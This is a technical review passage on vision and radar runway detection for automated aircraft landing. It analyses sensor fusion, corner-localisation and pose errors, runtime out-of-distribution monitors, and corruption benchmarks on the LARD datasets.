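Radar supplies its own signal, so it works equally well by day and by night. Radars built for landing use wavelengths of a few millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog weakens the signal very little. Burgess, Chang and colleagues explain in *Synthetic Vision Technology Demonstration* (1993) that 35 and 94 GHz (wavelengths of 8.6 and 3.2 mm) looked promising because water vapour and other gases absorb little at these frequencies. Raindrops are closer in size to these wavelengths, so heavy rain weakens the signal more than fog does, particularly at 94 GHz.

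Radar images are much coarser than camera images. *94 GHz MMW Imaging Radar System* (1991) describes a runway radar for aircraft that produces ten images per second, with a resolution of 0.35 degrees across the image and up to 3.5 m in range.

| Distance | Width of one radar cell | Width of one LARD 2.0 pixel | Radar cells across a 45 m runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 37 m | 6.8 m | 1.2 |
| 3 km | 18 m | 3.4 m | 2.5 |
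| 280 m | 1.7 m | 0.3 m | 26 |

At 3 km, only two or three radar cells span the width of the runway, so a corner detector has little detail to use. Software can estimate an edge's position to a fraction of a cell from how the echo strength changes between neighbouring cells, but noise and uneven ground limit how much this helps.

The 94 GHz radar also measured only distance and direction, not height, so its software had to assume a ground height to produce a picture like the view from the cockpit. If the runway is 10 m lower than assumed, it appears 0.2 degrees too high from 3 km away, which is about 3 pixels in a LARD 2.0 image. *All-Weather Landing* (2006), a news report, describes a later BAE Systems radar that addresses this problem by estimating an object's elevation angle from the difference in return times between two receiver channels.

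A runway usually appears as a dark strip in a radar image because smooth pavement reflects most of the signal away from the aircraft, while grass scatters some of it back. Snow on both surfaces can reduce this contrast. Vehicles, fences and buildings add strong echoes, and the radar's weaker side beams can pick up a metal hangar well outside the image. EASA requires the side beams to be at least 23 decibels (a factor of 200) weaker than the main beam.

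Radar engineers use the term "clutter" for unwanted echoes from the ground. In *Micro-UAV Detection with a Low-Grazing Angle Millimeter Wave Radar*, Ezuma, Ozdemir and colleagues (2019) used a 24 GHz radar on the ground to detect a small drone against clutter from rocky terrain. Their detector raised its threshold where the surroundings returned a stronger signal. A landing radar can't simply suppress ground echoes this way, because it needs echoes from the grass to outline the runway.

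Multipath adds false objects to the radar image. Part of the signal may reach the aircraft after an extra reflection from a building or a wet surface. Radar computes distance from half the total path, so a detour of 40 m produces a false echo 20 m beyond the real object. Unlike noise, this echo can persist from one image to the next and move smoothly as the aircraft approaches.

### What pilots and detectors have achieved

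The largest flight trial of these sensors is more than thirty years old. In the US programme that Burgess and colleagues describe, the team first tested radars and infrared cameras from a tower about 80 m above the ground, overlooking a runway, and measured the fog, rain and snow between the tower and the runway. They then installed radar and a mid-wave infrared camera in a Gulfstream II business jet and flew to 27 airports between May and December 1992. *Synthetic vision system flight test results and issues* (Radke and Ferguson, 1994) reports more than 200 approaches with the 35 GHz radar, which allowed the test pilots to land in weather that would have ruled out a visual approach.

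That is strong evidence that radar can reveal a runway through bad weather, but the pilots did much of the interpreting. They knew where to expect the runway, followed it over many images and had instruments to guide them. A landing system that computes its position from the runway's four corners needs accuracy that the trial didn't have to demonstrate. The evidence for more recent claims is weaker. In AIN's *Vu Systems Completes Development Testing* (2020), the head of a radar company says that test pilots could see a runway on radar in fog so dense that an infrared sensor showed nothing. The article gives no measured distances or visibility for this comparison.

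Automatic runway detection on these sensors predates modern neural networks. *Multi-Sensor-Based Enhanced Vision Techniques to Support Approach and Landing Operations*, Veneruso's doctoral thesis from Naples, reports that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) found runways in infrared images by tracing contours and in radar images by matching the dark strip with a known pattern. Learned detectors, such as the networks trained on RDD5000, now find runways in infrared images too, but their high scores are for detecting the runway's area rather than its edges.

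*Combining Visible and Infrared Spectrum Imagery using Machine Learning* (Goecks, Woods and Valasek, 2020) shows why a learned detector might benefit from using both visible and infrared images. Its network finds small drones using a long-wave infrared camera, which makes a warm drone stand out, and a visible camera, which has finer resolution. It worked despite sun glare and other heat sources in view. A runway is easier to detect than a drone because it is larger, but harder to detect by temperature because it has no motor to keep it warmer than its surroundings.

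### When combining sensors helps

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture or one position estimate. Its main benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail on 1 approach in 100. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on 1 approach in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables both on 1 approach in 1,000, the combined rate rises to about 1 in 900, and improving either sensor will hardly change it.

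Accuracy follows a similar rule. If two sensors have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the standard deviation of their average is

σ · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two sensors each have an error of σ, their average has an error of 0.71σ when the errors are independent (ρ = 0). When ρ = 0.8, the average has an error of 0.95σ, so the second sensor barely reduces the error. A filter that wrongly assumes independence would still compute 0.71σ in this case.

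A shared calibration error is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Suppose a visible and an infrared camera are mounted on the same bracket, which turns by 0.5 degrees. If attitude comes from inertial sensors, each camera's position estimate is off by about 26 m to the side at 3 km. The two estimates agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If each has a stated uncertainty of 5 m, the filter combines them into an estimate with a stated uncertainty of 3.5 m and the same 26 m error.

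Separate mounts would let the system detect a disagreement between the sensors, but the filter would still favor the sensor with the lower stated uncertainty. If the turned camera has a stated uncertainty of 3 m and a correctly aligned radar has one of 9 m, the filter gives the camera 90% of the weight, and the combined position is about 23 m off. A coarse sensor can therefore reveal an error in a fine one, but it can't correct that error unless the system first rejects the faulty measurement.

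A single cause can affect two sensors at once. Both may rely on the same runway coordinates, clock or power supply. Ice on the nose can cover both a camera window and a radar cover. Wet ground changes the visible image, the surface temperatures and the radar echoes. Dense advection fog can stop both visible and infrared cameras from working, although a long-wave infrared camera might still work in radiation fog of the same visibility.

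Veneruso's design guides an aircraft that lands vertically on a city landing pad. It combines two cameras, a radar, satellite navigation and inertial sensors in one filter. A learned detector finds the pad in the camera images, and the measurement enters the filter only if the computed pose passes a check. The radar detects four strong reflectors at the corners of the landing area. In the simulations, the forward camera delivered its first usable image 200 m from the pad in normal visibility but 89 m away in dense fog. The radar supplied measurements from further out, and the cameras gave centimetre-level accuracy near the pad.

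The radar in this design depends partly on the other sensors. The software matches each echo to a reflector using the filter's prediction of the aircraft's position and the surveyed positions of the reflectors. If an earlier camera error has shifted the prediction far enough to one side, the software could match the wrong echoes and appear to confirm the error. The flight experiments in the thesis tested the camera processing with small drones over a scaled-down pad, so the evidence for the radar's contribution comes from simulation.

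Fusion inside a neural network also needs closely aligned images. At LARD 2.0 image resolution, mounting two cameras 20 cm apart shifts a runway 3 km away by only 0.06 pixels between their images. A 0.1-degree angle between the cameras shifts one image by 1.5 pixels at every distance. The RDD5000 network tolerates misaligned pairs, which protects detection from small mounting errors but does not help the pose solver determine which camera has moved.

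## How a changed image becomes a wrong position

Haze, low sun or a turned camera changes the pixels in the image. The runway detector, the corner network and the pose solver convert that image into a position, and a filter usually combines successive positions. The rest of the aircraft receives only the resulting position.

### From a weak edge to a wrong corner

The early layers of a vision network respond to local differences in brightness, such as the edge between asphalt and grass. Later layers combine these responses into a confidence score for each candidate runway box. Lower contrast weakens the responses, and a distant runway covers too few pixels to make up for much of the loss. At 6 km in a LARD 2.0 image, each side of the runway is about 16 pixels long. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector returns no box and the system cannot estimate the aircraft's position from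 that frame. This is often the least harmful failure, because the aircraft can briefly rely on its other sensors or go around.

A box that cuts off part of the runway causes a more serious problem. If haze has hidden the far end, the box may stop short of it, leaving two corners out of the crop. The corner network still returns positions for all four. Designers can prevent this by enlarging the box enough to keep the whole runway inside.

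Corner estimates can also shift when the crop is complete. The corner network of Valentin and colleagues estimates each corner by averaging grid positions, weighted by probability. Suppose haze spreads 2% of the probability evenly over the crop and leaves the rest at the true corner. The average of an even spread is the centre of the crop, so the estimate moves 2% of the way towards the centre, or 1.6 pixels for a corner 80 pixels away. All four estimates move inwards together, which makes the runway look smaller and further away. A network can learn to offset the usual amount of spread, but haze can change that amount.

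Theau and Ducoffe's system uses a single network that can return several candidate runways, and it keeps the one with the highest confidence. A slight change in the image can reverse the confidence ranking of two candidates. If the aircraft is approaching one of two identical parallel runways 200 m apart, the network may switch to the other and locate its corners perfectly. The solver then matches those corners with the surveyed corners of the intended runway, and the computed position is 200 m too far to one side.

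### Relying on appearance that came with the runway

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training images. Any feature that helps predict the corners can reduce that error, whether or not it belongs to the runway. If every training runway lies in green grass under a high sun, then green grass and short shadows are useful evidence. Researchers call reliance on such evidence shortcut learning. Test images with the same grass and sun can't reveal the shortcut, because it works on them too.

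A hypothetical detector shows the effect on confidence. It adds 4 points for familiar surroundings and 2 for the shape of a runway, then subtracts 3. It converts the total, s, into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| Image | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Runway in familiar surroundings | 3 | 0.95 |
| Familiar surroundings without a runway | 1 | 0.73 |
| Runway in unfamiliar surroundings | −1 | 0.27 |

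With a threshold of 0.5, this detector draws a false box in the second image and misses the runway in the third. Its confidence depends only on how much of the learned evidence an image contains. The formula has no term that lowers the confidence when the image as a whole is unlike the training data.

Predicted uncertainties for the corners have a similar weakness. Klushyn and colleagues fit theirs to the network's errors on training images, and they point out that the result is specific to images of that kind.

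### Separating content from style

In a May 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues looked inside a corner network for this kind of reliance. The network is a vision transformer. It splits a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 by 16 squares, processes them together, and computes a list of 384 numbers for each. The last step scores the squares by multiplying each list by one set of weights per corner, then uses the weighted average described above to turn the scores into corner positions. This step has only about 1,500 weights, so almost everything the network has learned about runways must be in the lists.

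A single number in a list has no clear meaning on its own. The team therefore treated each list z as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + ... + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each pattern d is a list of 384 numbers, and at most eight of the amounts x can be nonzero. The K-SVD algorithm finds the patterns by alternately choosing those that best reproduce each list and adjusting them to fit the lists better. The team ran it on about 237,000 lists from 47,472 test images, favouring the squares that mattered most for the corners because sky and fields would otherwise have dominated. The patterns reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the lists.

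The team then measured how often each pattern was active in images from X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps, and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. A pattern that is active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of the squares gets a value below 0.1. One that is active in 30% of the squares from one source and 2% from each of the others gets a value above 1. The team split the patterns at the median, calling the half with the lowest values "content" and the other half "style", so the method produces equal numbers of both in any network.

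To measure how much the network relies on each pattern, the team computed

score = ‖W d‖ · mean |x|

where W contains the weights of the last step. The first factor measures how strongly that step responds to the pattern, and the second how strongly the pattern is present on average. The 82% mentioned earlier for the content patterns is their share of the total score. It had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points over five training runs. If the last step had ignored the distinction, the share would have been near 50%. The team also looked at the image squares that activated a few selected patterns most strongly. The content patterns responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the style patterns to rendering artefacts and ground textures.

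The score does not prove that the content patterns cause the network's accuracy. The team would have to switch off individual patterns and measure the change in corner error to show that, and they leave this test to future work.

"Style" in this study means a difference between image sources. Valentin and colleagues list haze and time of day as examples of style, but they did not test weather or night, and LARD 2.0 contains neither. A pattern that responds only to sharp, sunlit threshold stripes would be about equally common in all four sources and count as content, although it would disappear in fog or after dark. The team acknowledges this problem and gives clear skies as an example of something all four sources may share. The 82% therefore suggests that the network depends mostly on features common to the four renderers, but it does not show how many of those features would still be present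 in different weather.

### A monitor built from 34 patterns

The team used the same patterns to build a runtime monitor, which estimates whether a crop is within the model scope. It averages the lists, weighting each square by its influence on the corners, and breaks the average down into at most eight patterns. With aⱼ = 1 if pattern j is active and 0 if it isn't, the monitor computes

P(in scope) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ βⱼaⱼ))

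The team required b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive, so an active pattern can only raise the probability, and a crop with none of the relevant patterns fails. A penalty on large values of β set most of them to zero. At one penalty setting, about 34 of the 512 patterns remained, and 78% of those were content patterns.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen crop from the accepted group higher than one from the rejected group. The accepted group consisted of ordinary LARD 2.0 crops containing the whole runway. The rejected group consisted of crops from the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame.

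This artificial test is much easier than the monitor's task in flight. It shows that the monitor can usually distinguish a crop containing the runway corners from one without them. Neither group included runways in fog, under snow or at night, and the team did not test whether the score falls as the corner error grows. They also derived the 512 patterns from the same collection of test images. Fog that suppressed the pattern for threshold stripes would lower the score, so the monitor might work in such conditions, but it still needs to be tested on images taken in them.

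### From pixels to metres

At 6 km, a 45 m runway is 6.65 pixels wide in a LARD 2.0 image. A system that judged distance from this width w alone would compute

d = 887 × 45 / w

If an aircraft were 6,000 m from the runway, measuring the runway one pixel too wide would give a distance of 5,220 m, 780 m too close. Measuring it one pixel too narrow would give 7,060 m, 1,060 m too far. This error grows with the square of the distance, so a one-pixel mistake shifts the estimate by about 225 m at 3 km and 25 m at 1 km.

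Four corners also show how far each end of the runway lies below the horizon. At 6 km on the usual 3-degree path, these distances are 48.8 pixels for the near end of a 3 km runway and 32.6 for the far end. Their ratio is (d + 3,000) / d at any height, so

d = 3,000 / (v_near / v_far − 1)

A one-pixel error in v_near now moves the estimate by 350 to 390 m. If an altimeter supplies the height above the runway, v_near alone gives the distance, and the same error moves the estimate by about 120 m.

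This improvement depends on knowing where the horizon is, which requires knowing the aircraft's pitch. A pitch error of 0.1 degrees shifts both ends of the runway by 1.5 pixels and changes the distance given by the ratio formula by about 285 m. If the solver has to estimate the attitude from the same four corners, almost all of the improvement disappears. As the aircraft moves forward, both ends of the runway move down in the image, but a suitable change in height and pitch produces the same movement, so only the width can distinguish between the two causes.

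The next table gives the standard deviation of each position error for an aircraft on the centreline. The calculation assumes independent random errors of one pixel in both coordinates of every corner, and that small changes in the image have a linear effect on the estimated position. The first figure in each cell is for a solver that also estimates attitude, and the second is for one given the exact attitude.

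| Distance | Along the track | To the side | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 1,170 m / 440 m | 62 m / 4 m | 109 m / 22 m |
| 3 km | 310 m / 160 m | 18 m / 2 m | 28 m / 9 m |
| 1 km | 35 m / 31 m | 3 m / 1 m | 3 m / 2 m |

The along-track error is the largest in every row because forward movement barely changes the view. At 6 km, moving 10 m sideways shifts the near end of the runway by 1.5 pixels. Moving 10 m forward widens it by 0.01 pixels and lowers it by 0.08.

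Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, found the same order with a much sharper simulated camera (focal length about 7,350 pixels). Their figures are limits that the error should exceed only very rarely, even if one corner is badly wrong, so they are far larger than typical errors. At 2 km, when the solver estimated attitude, the along-track limit was over 700 m and the lateral and vertical limits were between 24 and 52 m. When the solver was given the attitude, the along-track limit was under 140 m and the other two were between about 2.5 and 6 m.

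The limits shrink in proportion to the pixel error, and also when the network locates more points. At 1 km, the along-track limit fell from over 400 m with the four corners to under 26 m with 30 points along the runway edges. This calculation assumes that the errors at each point are independent. If glare shifts a whole edge, the points along it move together, and adding more points helps much less. Extra points also help when the corners leave the frame. The system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) matches camera frames to stored reference images, and switches from the corners to the aiming-point markings when the aircraft is less than 20 m from the runway.

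The direction of the corner errors matters as much as their size. Suppose the aircraft is 3 km from the runway and the solver receives its exact attitude. If all four corners move one pixel to the right, the runway's width in the image stays the same and the computed position shifts only 4 m sideways. If the two edges move one pixel outwards, the runway looks wider and the computed distance falls by about 140 m.

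An error at one end of the runway can also affect the whole position estimate. In one example from the 2025 study by Valentin and colleagues, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. From 3 km out, such a mistake would move the far corners by less than one pixel in a LARD 2.0 image. The ratio formula would then place the aircraft about 195 m too far away and 11 m too high. Checking how well the corners fit the known runway can catch this kind of error if the predicted uncertainties are small enough, but it can't catch errors that move all the corners as a real change of position would.

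### Errors in the complete pipeline

Theau and Ducoffe measured position errors on 1,000 LARD 2.0 images. With the corners from their network, the median error was 201 m, or 5.9% of the distance. With attitude unknown, the linear calculation used for the table gives an error of this size at 3.5 km if the corners are off by about 0.7 pixels.

Even with the labelled corners, the median error was 70 m. The paper doesn't explain this, but rounding the labels to whole pixels would alone produce a median error of about 80 m at 3.5 km. A second solver had a median error of 6.8% on the network's corners but a mean of 58.6%, so a few images must have produced very large errors.

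The team then rotated 100 images to imitate a banking aircraft, changed their contrast, and searched for the combination that caused the largest error in each image. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median of these worst errors exceeded 1,000 m. A runway that the network missed counted as an error of 5,000 m, so the result combines missed runways with wrong positions. The team tested rotation with and without contrast changes but never contrast alone, so the result also doesn't show the effect of lower contrast by itself.

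The system was most sensitive to rotation at close range. Within about 2.6 km, rotations of around 15 degrees made it fail on 90% of the images, compared with about 30 degrees further out. The training data, LARD 2.0, contains no banks above 10 degrees within 2.5 km, so the network had not seen steeply banked views of a nearby runway. This may explain the difference, but Theau and Ducoffe did not test it.

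### What filtering over time can remove

A landing system receives many images per second, and averaging their positions reduces random errors. Suppose each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ and a constant bias b. The typical error of the average of N positions is

√(b² + σ² / N)

With σ = 160 m and b = 50 m, the error is 168 m for one frame, 59 m for 25 frames and 52 m for 100. More frames can't bring it below 50 m.

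Landing systems usually use a Kalman filter instead of a plain average, because the aircraft is moving. The filter predicts the next position from the last position and speed, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. If that part is a constant fraction K and the prediction is otherwise correct, a bias b in the measurements produces this error after t updates:

b · (1 − (1 − K)^t)

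With K = 0.1, the filtered position contains 65% of the bias after 10 frames and 96% after 30 frames, which is one second at 30 frames per second. Measurements from other sensors reduce the bias more when the filter gives them more weight.

In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested a Kalman filter on sensor data from one real approach. The filter halved the predicted spread of the position in all three directions. This spread still matched the actual errors in each direction separately, but no longer matched them for the three directions together.

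The standard filter assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent, so the team used measurements at least one second apart, by which time the correlation between errors had fallen below a third of its maximum. Using every frame would have made the filter underestimate its error. If the errors in 30 frames have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the error of their average is still 95% of a single frame's, but a filter that treats them as independent would compute 18%.

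Many of the errors that distribution shift causes persist in this way, because their causes, such as a partly cleared runway or a turned camera, stay the same during the approach. Some of these biases change with distance in a way that another sensor can reveal. If ploughs have cleared only 30 m of a runway's 45 m width, a system that judges distance by width computes 4,500 m when the aircraft is 3,000 m away. The computed distance also shrinks at 105 m/s while the aircraft flies at 70 m/s, so comparing that rate with inertial or satellite speed would expose the error. The half-degree camera turn is much harder to notice, because its 26 m sideways error at 3 km shrinks at only 0.6 m/s, which looks like a slight drift in a crosswind.

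## Measuring the loss of performance before flight

Before a landing system flies, engineers can calculate a distance between two sets of images, such as clear and foggy approaches. They can also measure the detector's error in each condition, or worsen one condition step by step and record how the error grows. Engineers can calculate the distance without labels, but to measure error they need labelled images from the condition they are testing, and these are scarce for fog, snow and night.

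### The distance between two sets of images

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. One common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Engineers describe each image by a list of numbers, such as the output of a general-purpose vision network. They then choose a similarity function k, which equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as the lists move apart. For sets A and B,

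MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

where a and a′ are different images from A, and b and b′ are different images from B. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

For example, two clear images might have an average brightness of 100 and 110, and two hazy ones 120 and 130. The similarity between two images is k = exp(−D² / 200), where D is their difference in brightness. It is 0.607 within each set and averages 0.222 between clear and hazy images, so the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

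To judge whether 0.77 is large, engineers pool the images, split them again at random and repeat the calculation. Four images can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives the largest of the three values, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four images are too few to show a difference. With thousands of images, the same test can detect a change in file compression that has no effect on the detector.

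A large distance between two sets of images does not necessarily mean a large detection error, because the distance also reflects differences that don't affect the detector. When fields turn from green to yellow, much of the image changes, but the runway may be as easy to find as before. A small distance can also accompany a large error. For example, a water droplet can hide a faraway runway while changing only a tiny part of the image.

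Dario and colleagues used a check of four simple image properties to flag unusual images. The check flagged 94.7% of the images with the heaviest artificial fog, but the detector made errors on only 29.3% of them. With moderate frosted blur, the check flagged 19.4% of the images and the detector made errors on 38.6%.

Theory puts an upper limit on the loss of performance. If the correct answers stay the same and only a tenth of the images change, the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. But fog alters almost every pixel of every image, so the limit is close to 100 points, which is too high to be much help in estimating the actual loss. Engineers have to measure that loss by running the detector on labelled images.

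### Errors under artificial corruption

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published such a test. They trained a very small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 clear rendered images from the first LARD and tested it on 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 other runways. Each test image contains one labelled runway. The detector kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.695. The team counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, and a box with an IoU below 0.7 counted as both a miss and a false box.

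The detector made errors on 20.2% of the clean images. This is slightly inconsistent with the paper's reported recall of 0.781, which would mean the detector missed a runway in 21.9% of the images. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from using two confidence thresholds.

The team then applied five types of corruption to every image, each at three severities, producing 33,180 more test images. They took the corruptions from a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built for ordinary photographs. The percentages below are the shares of images with an error, with no runtime monitor to reject images.

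| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Every corruption raised the error rate, even at the lowest severity. How the error grows with severity depends on the corruption, so testing at a single severity could be misleading. Defocus is the second mildest corruption at the lowest severity and the second worst at the highest, whereas the error from frosted blur barely grows beyond medium severity.

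The table doesn't separate missed runways from badly placed boxes, although their consequences differ. If noise mostly lowers the detector's confidence, many of the errors in the last row are frames without a box, which briefly leave the system without a position. A lower confidence threshold might recover some of these runways but also produce more false boxes.

### What a severity level means

The table can't show that noise is more dangerous than fog, because the severity levels have no common unit. Noise is measured by its standard deviation, blur by its width in pixels, and fog by its density. Someone has to choose three values for each, so "large" noise may be far more extreme than "large" fog, and may also be far rarer in service.

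One way to match the severity of different degradations is to compare how much each lowers the ratio of contrast to noise at a runway edge. Suppose paint and asphalt differ by 100 brightness steps and the camera's noise is 2 steps, a ratio of 50. Fog that leaves 17% of the contrast lowers the ratio to 8.5. Noise of 12 steps in clear air lowers it to 8.3, so the two are about equally severe. This measure doesn't work for blur, which smears the edge but leaves the brightness difference between large surfaces intact.

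Engineers also need physical units to set limits for the operational design domain (ODD). A crew could check a limit of "visibility of at least 5 km" against a weather report, but not one of "fog no worse than medium".

Another weakness of the fog results is that the simulated fog leaves the far end of a runway too clear. Ordinary photographs contain no distance measurements, so a fog effect designed for them has to apply the same amount of fog to near and far objects.

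The first LARD dataset covers approaches from about 5.6 km to 150 m before the aiming point. An artificial veil that left 25% of the contrast everywhere would be too thin for distant runways and too thick for close ones, because in real fog with a visibility of 5 km, an object would keep 3.5% of its contrast at 5.6 km and 55% at 1 km. The error rate of 29.3% may therefore understate the effect of real fog, particularly early in the approach, when the system first has to find the runway.

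### When only the mix of conditions changes

Dario and colleagues' figures show how much the mix of conditions alone can change the overall error. If q is the share of test images with the heaviest fog and the rest are clean, then

overall error = 20.2% · (1 − q) + 29.3% · q

| Share of foggy images | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 21.1% |
| 30% | 22.9% |
| 50% | 24.8% |
| 100% | 29.3% |

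A detector with these error rates would meet an overall error limit of 21% if fog appeared in at most 8.8% of the images. On a foggy approach, its error rate would still be 29.3%.

The mix of conditions in a test set can also reverse a comparison between two detectors. Suppose a new detector lowers the error to 19% in clear air and 27% in fog. On a test set with 80% foggy images, its overall error is 25.4%. The older detector, tested on a set with 10% foggy images, has an overall error of 21.1% and looks better, although it is worse in both conditions. Reporting the error separately for each condition avoids this mistake.

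A small group of difficult images can almost disappear in an average. Zouzou and colleagues use a LARD test set of 2,315 images that combines synthetic and real ones. By the count of Ducoffe and colleagues, only 103 are real, or 4.4%. Even if a detector failed on every real frame, the overall error would rise by at most 4.4 percentage points. (Ducoffe and colleagues list 2,221 synthetic test images, but only Dario and colleagues' figure of 2,212 adds up to the stated total.)

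### Corrupted copies, paired renderings and flight footage

Test images for a new condition can come from three sources, which differ in how much the engineers control:

| Test images | What stays the same | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies | Scene, pose and labels | One artificial effect | The effect may not resemble the real condition |
| Paired renderings | Airport and pose | Textures, buildings and lighting | LARD 2.0 has them only in clear conditions |
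| Flight footage | Nothing by design | Everything at once | Few landings, and often an unknown pose |

Comparing paired images of the same runways makes small changes easier to measure, because runways that are hard to detect in any weather add errors to both halves of the test. In the corruption experiment, the heaviest fog raised the number of images with errors from about 447 to 648 out of the same 2,212. The net increase of 201 could consist of, for example, 230 images newly wrong and 29 newly right. Engineers who count the two groups separately can examine the images where fog introduced errors.

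LARD 2.0 provides another kind of pair, because its five image sources render the same poses. But Bougacha and colleagues point out that a pose near the edge of the approach cone in one source may lie outside it in another. Some poses also lack a full set of five images, because the team discarded faulty ones. A fair comparison would use only the poses that remain in both sources.

A flight simulator could combine the advantages of both methods. It could render the same pose in clear air and in fog that thickens with distance, and the labels would stay valid as long as the runway corners were visible. The weather subsets that Bougacha and colleagues plan would allow this test. The test would still use a virtual camera, so engineers would need flight footage to check whether the simulated loss of performance matches the real one.

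### Scores on real LARD images

*YOLO-RWY* also gives scores for LARD's synthetic test set, which can be compared with those for the ordinary ("nominal") and harder ("edge") real frames. The table shows the averaged mAP for different image widths in training and testing:

| Width in training / testing | Synthetic | Ordinary real | Harder real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 / 640 pixels | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
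| 640 / 1,280 pixels | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |
| 1,280 / 1,280 pixels | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 |

In the first row, the score falls by 0.149 from synthetic to ordinary real images. The gap shrinks to 0.041 when the same network receives larger test images, so low resolution evidently caused much of the loss that might otherwise be attributed to rendering. Many of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide, and reducing them to 640 pixels removes five-sixths of the detail in each direction.

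The gap between ordinary and harder real frames instead grows from 0.198 to 0.227, so more pixels alone don't solve whatever makes the harder frames difficult. The harder frames include rain, snow, fog, backlighting and low light, but the paper gives no separate score for any of these conditions, so readers can't tell whether the detector handles rain well but fails in snow, for example.

The combined score on all real frames is 0.578, much closer to the score for ordinary frames than to the score for harder ones, so it mostly reflects performance in ordinary conditions. If mAP behaved like a plain average, about one real frame in six would belong to the harder group.

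Distance also affects the comparison. On ordinary real frames from 80 to 160 seconds before landing, the modified detector scored 683% higher than the standard one. Since no score can exceed 1, the standard detector must have scored below 0.13 on these frames. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s is 5.6 km away 80 seconds before landing, which is about the greatest distance in the synthetic training images. Some of the loss on real frames may therefore occur because the runways are further away than any in training.

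The synthetic score was also unreliable for choosing between networks. Retraining at 1,280 pixels raised it from 0.785 to 0.848 but lowered the score on harder real frames from 0.517 to 0.489. The researchers also tried eight add-on modules that let a network give more weight to certain parts of an image. Five of them kept the synthetic score about the same or raised it slightly, but lowered the score on every real test set. The module they chose lowered the synthetic score slightly, from 0.754 to 0.751, and raised the score on harder real frames from 0.348 to 0.366. That gain is small, and the team chose the module by its scores on the real frames, so those frames are not a fully independent test of it.

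### Why frames from one approach are not independent tests

*Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*, a master's thesis written at Airbus (Zouzou, 2025), sets a requirement of 20 frames per second for the detector. An aircraft at 70 m/s takes about 82 seconds to fly from 6 km to 280 m before the threshold, so at that rate a camera records more than 1,600 frames of a single landing. They all show the same runway through the same camera, in nearly the same weather and light. If the runway markings are worn or the lens is dirty, the detector may fail on hundreds of these frames for the same reason.

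Statisticians can estimate how many independent images such a set is worth. If n images come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 1,600 frames from one approach are equivalent to about two independent images. Recording at a higher frame rate would hardly change this, because the effective number of images from a single approach can't exceed 1/ρ. The 683 real test images of Fritsch and colleagues come from 38 approaches, about 18 from each. With the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 72 independent images.

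Synthetic test sets have the same problem, because they contain many views of each runway. Dario and colleagues' test set has 28 images per runway. If all 2,212 images were independent, the standard error of the 20.2% error rate would be about 0.9 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same runway, the set is equivalent to 243 independent images and the standard error is 2.6 points. The true correlation is unknown, but the team could estimate the uncertainty without knowing it by repeatedly drawing whole runways at random from the test set and recalculating the error rate.

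Similar frames can also inflate a validation score. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a runway together when they split their data. *YOLO-RWY* used a random fifth of the training images for validation, so views of the same runways almost certainly appeared in both the training and validation sets. The separate synthetic test set doesn't have this problem because its airports don't appear in the training data.

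Further training on the ordinary real frames improved performance on the harder ones. This gain likewise measures transfer to new landings only if no video contributed frames to both groups.

In bad-weather tests, the number of separate approaches in each condition matters more than the number of frames. Forty foggy frames from one landing all come from the same fog, with one droplet size and one cloud base, so engineers can't use them to measure how the detector's error varies from one foggy day to the next. In the two-sample test, engineers should also shuffle whole approaches rather than single frames, because shuffling single frames makes almost any two landings appear to come from different distributions.

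## Detecting shifted input during the approach

A runtime monitor has no labels during the approach, so it has to accept or reject each input or prediction on indirect evidence. This evidence can come from the aircraft's position, the image, the network's internal state, or how well the predicted corners fit the surveyed runway.

### Three monitors in a row

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three monitors that check each image in turn. The position monitor and the image monitor run before the detector, and the feature monitor runs after it.

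The position monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone from the operational design domain (ODD):

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Angle of descent | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
| Angle to the side of the centreline | Up to 4 degrees |
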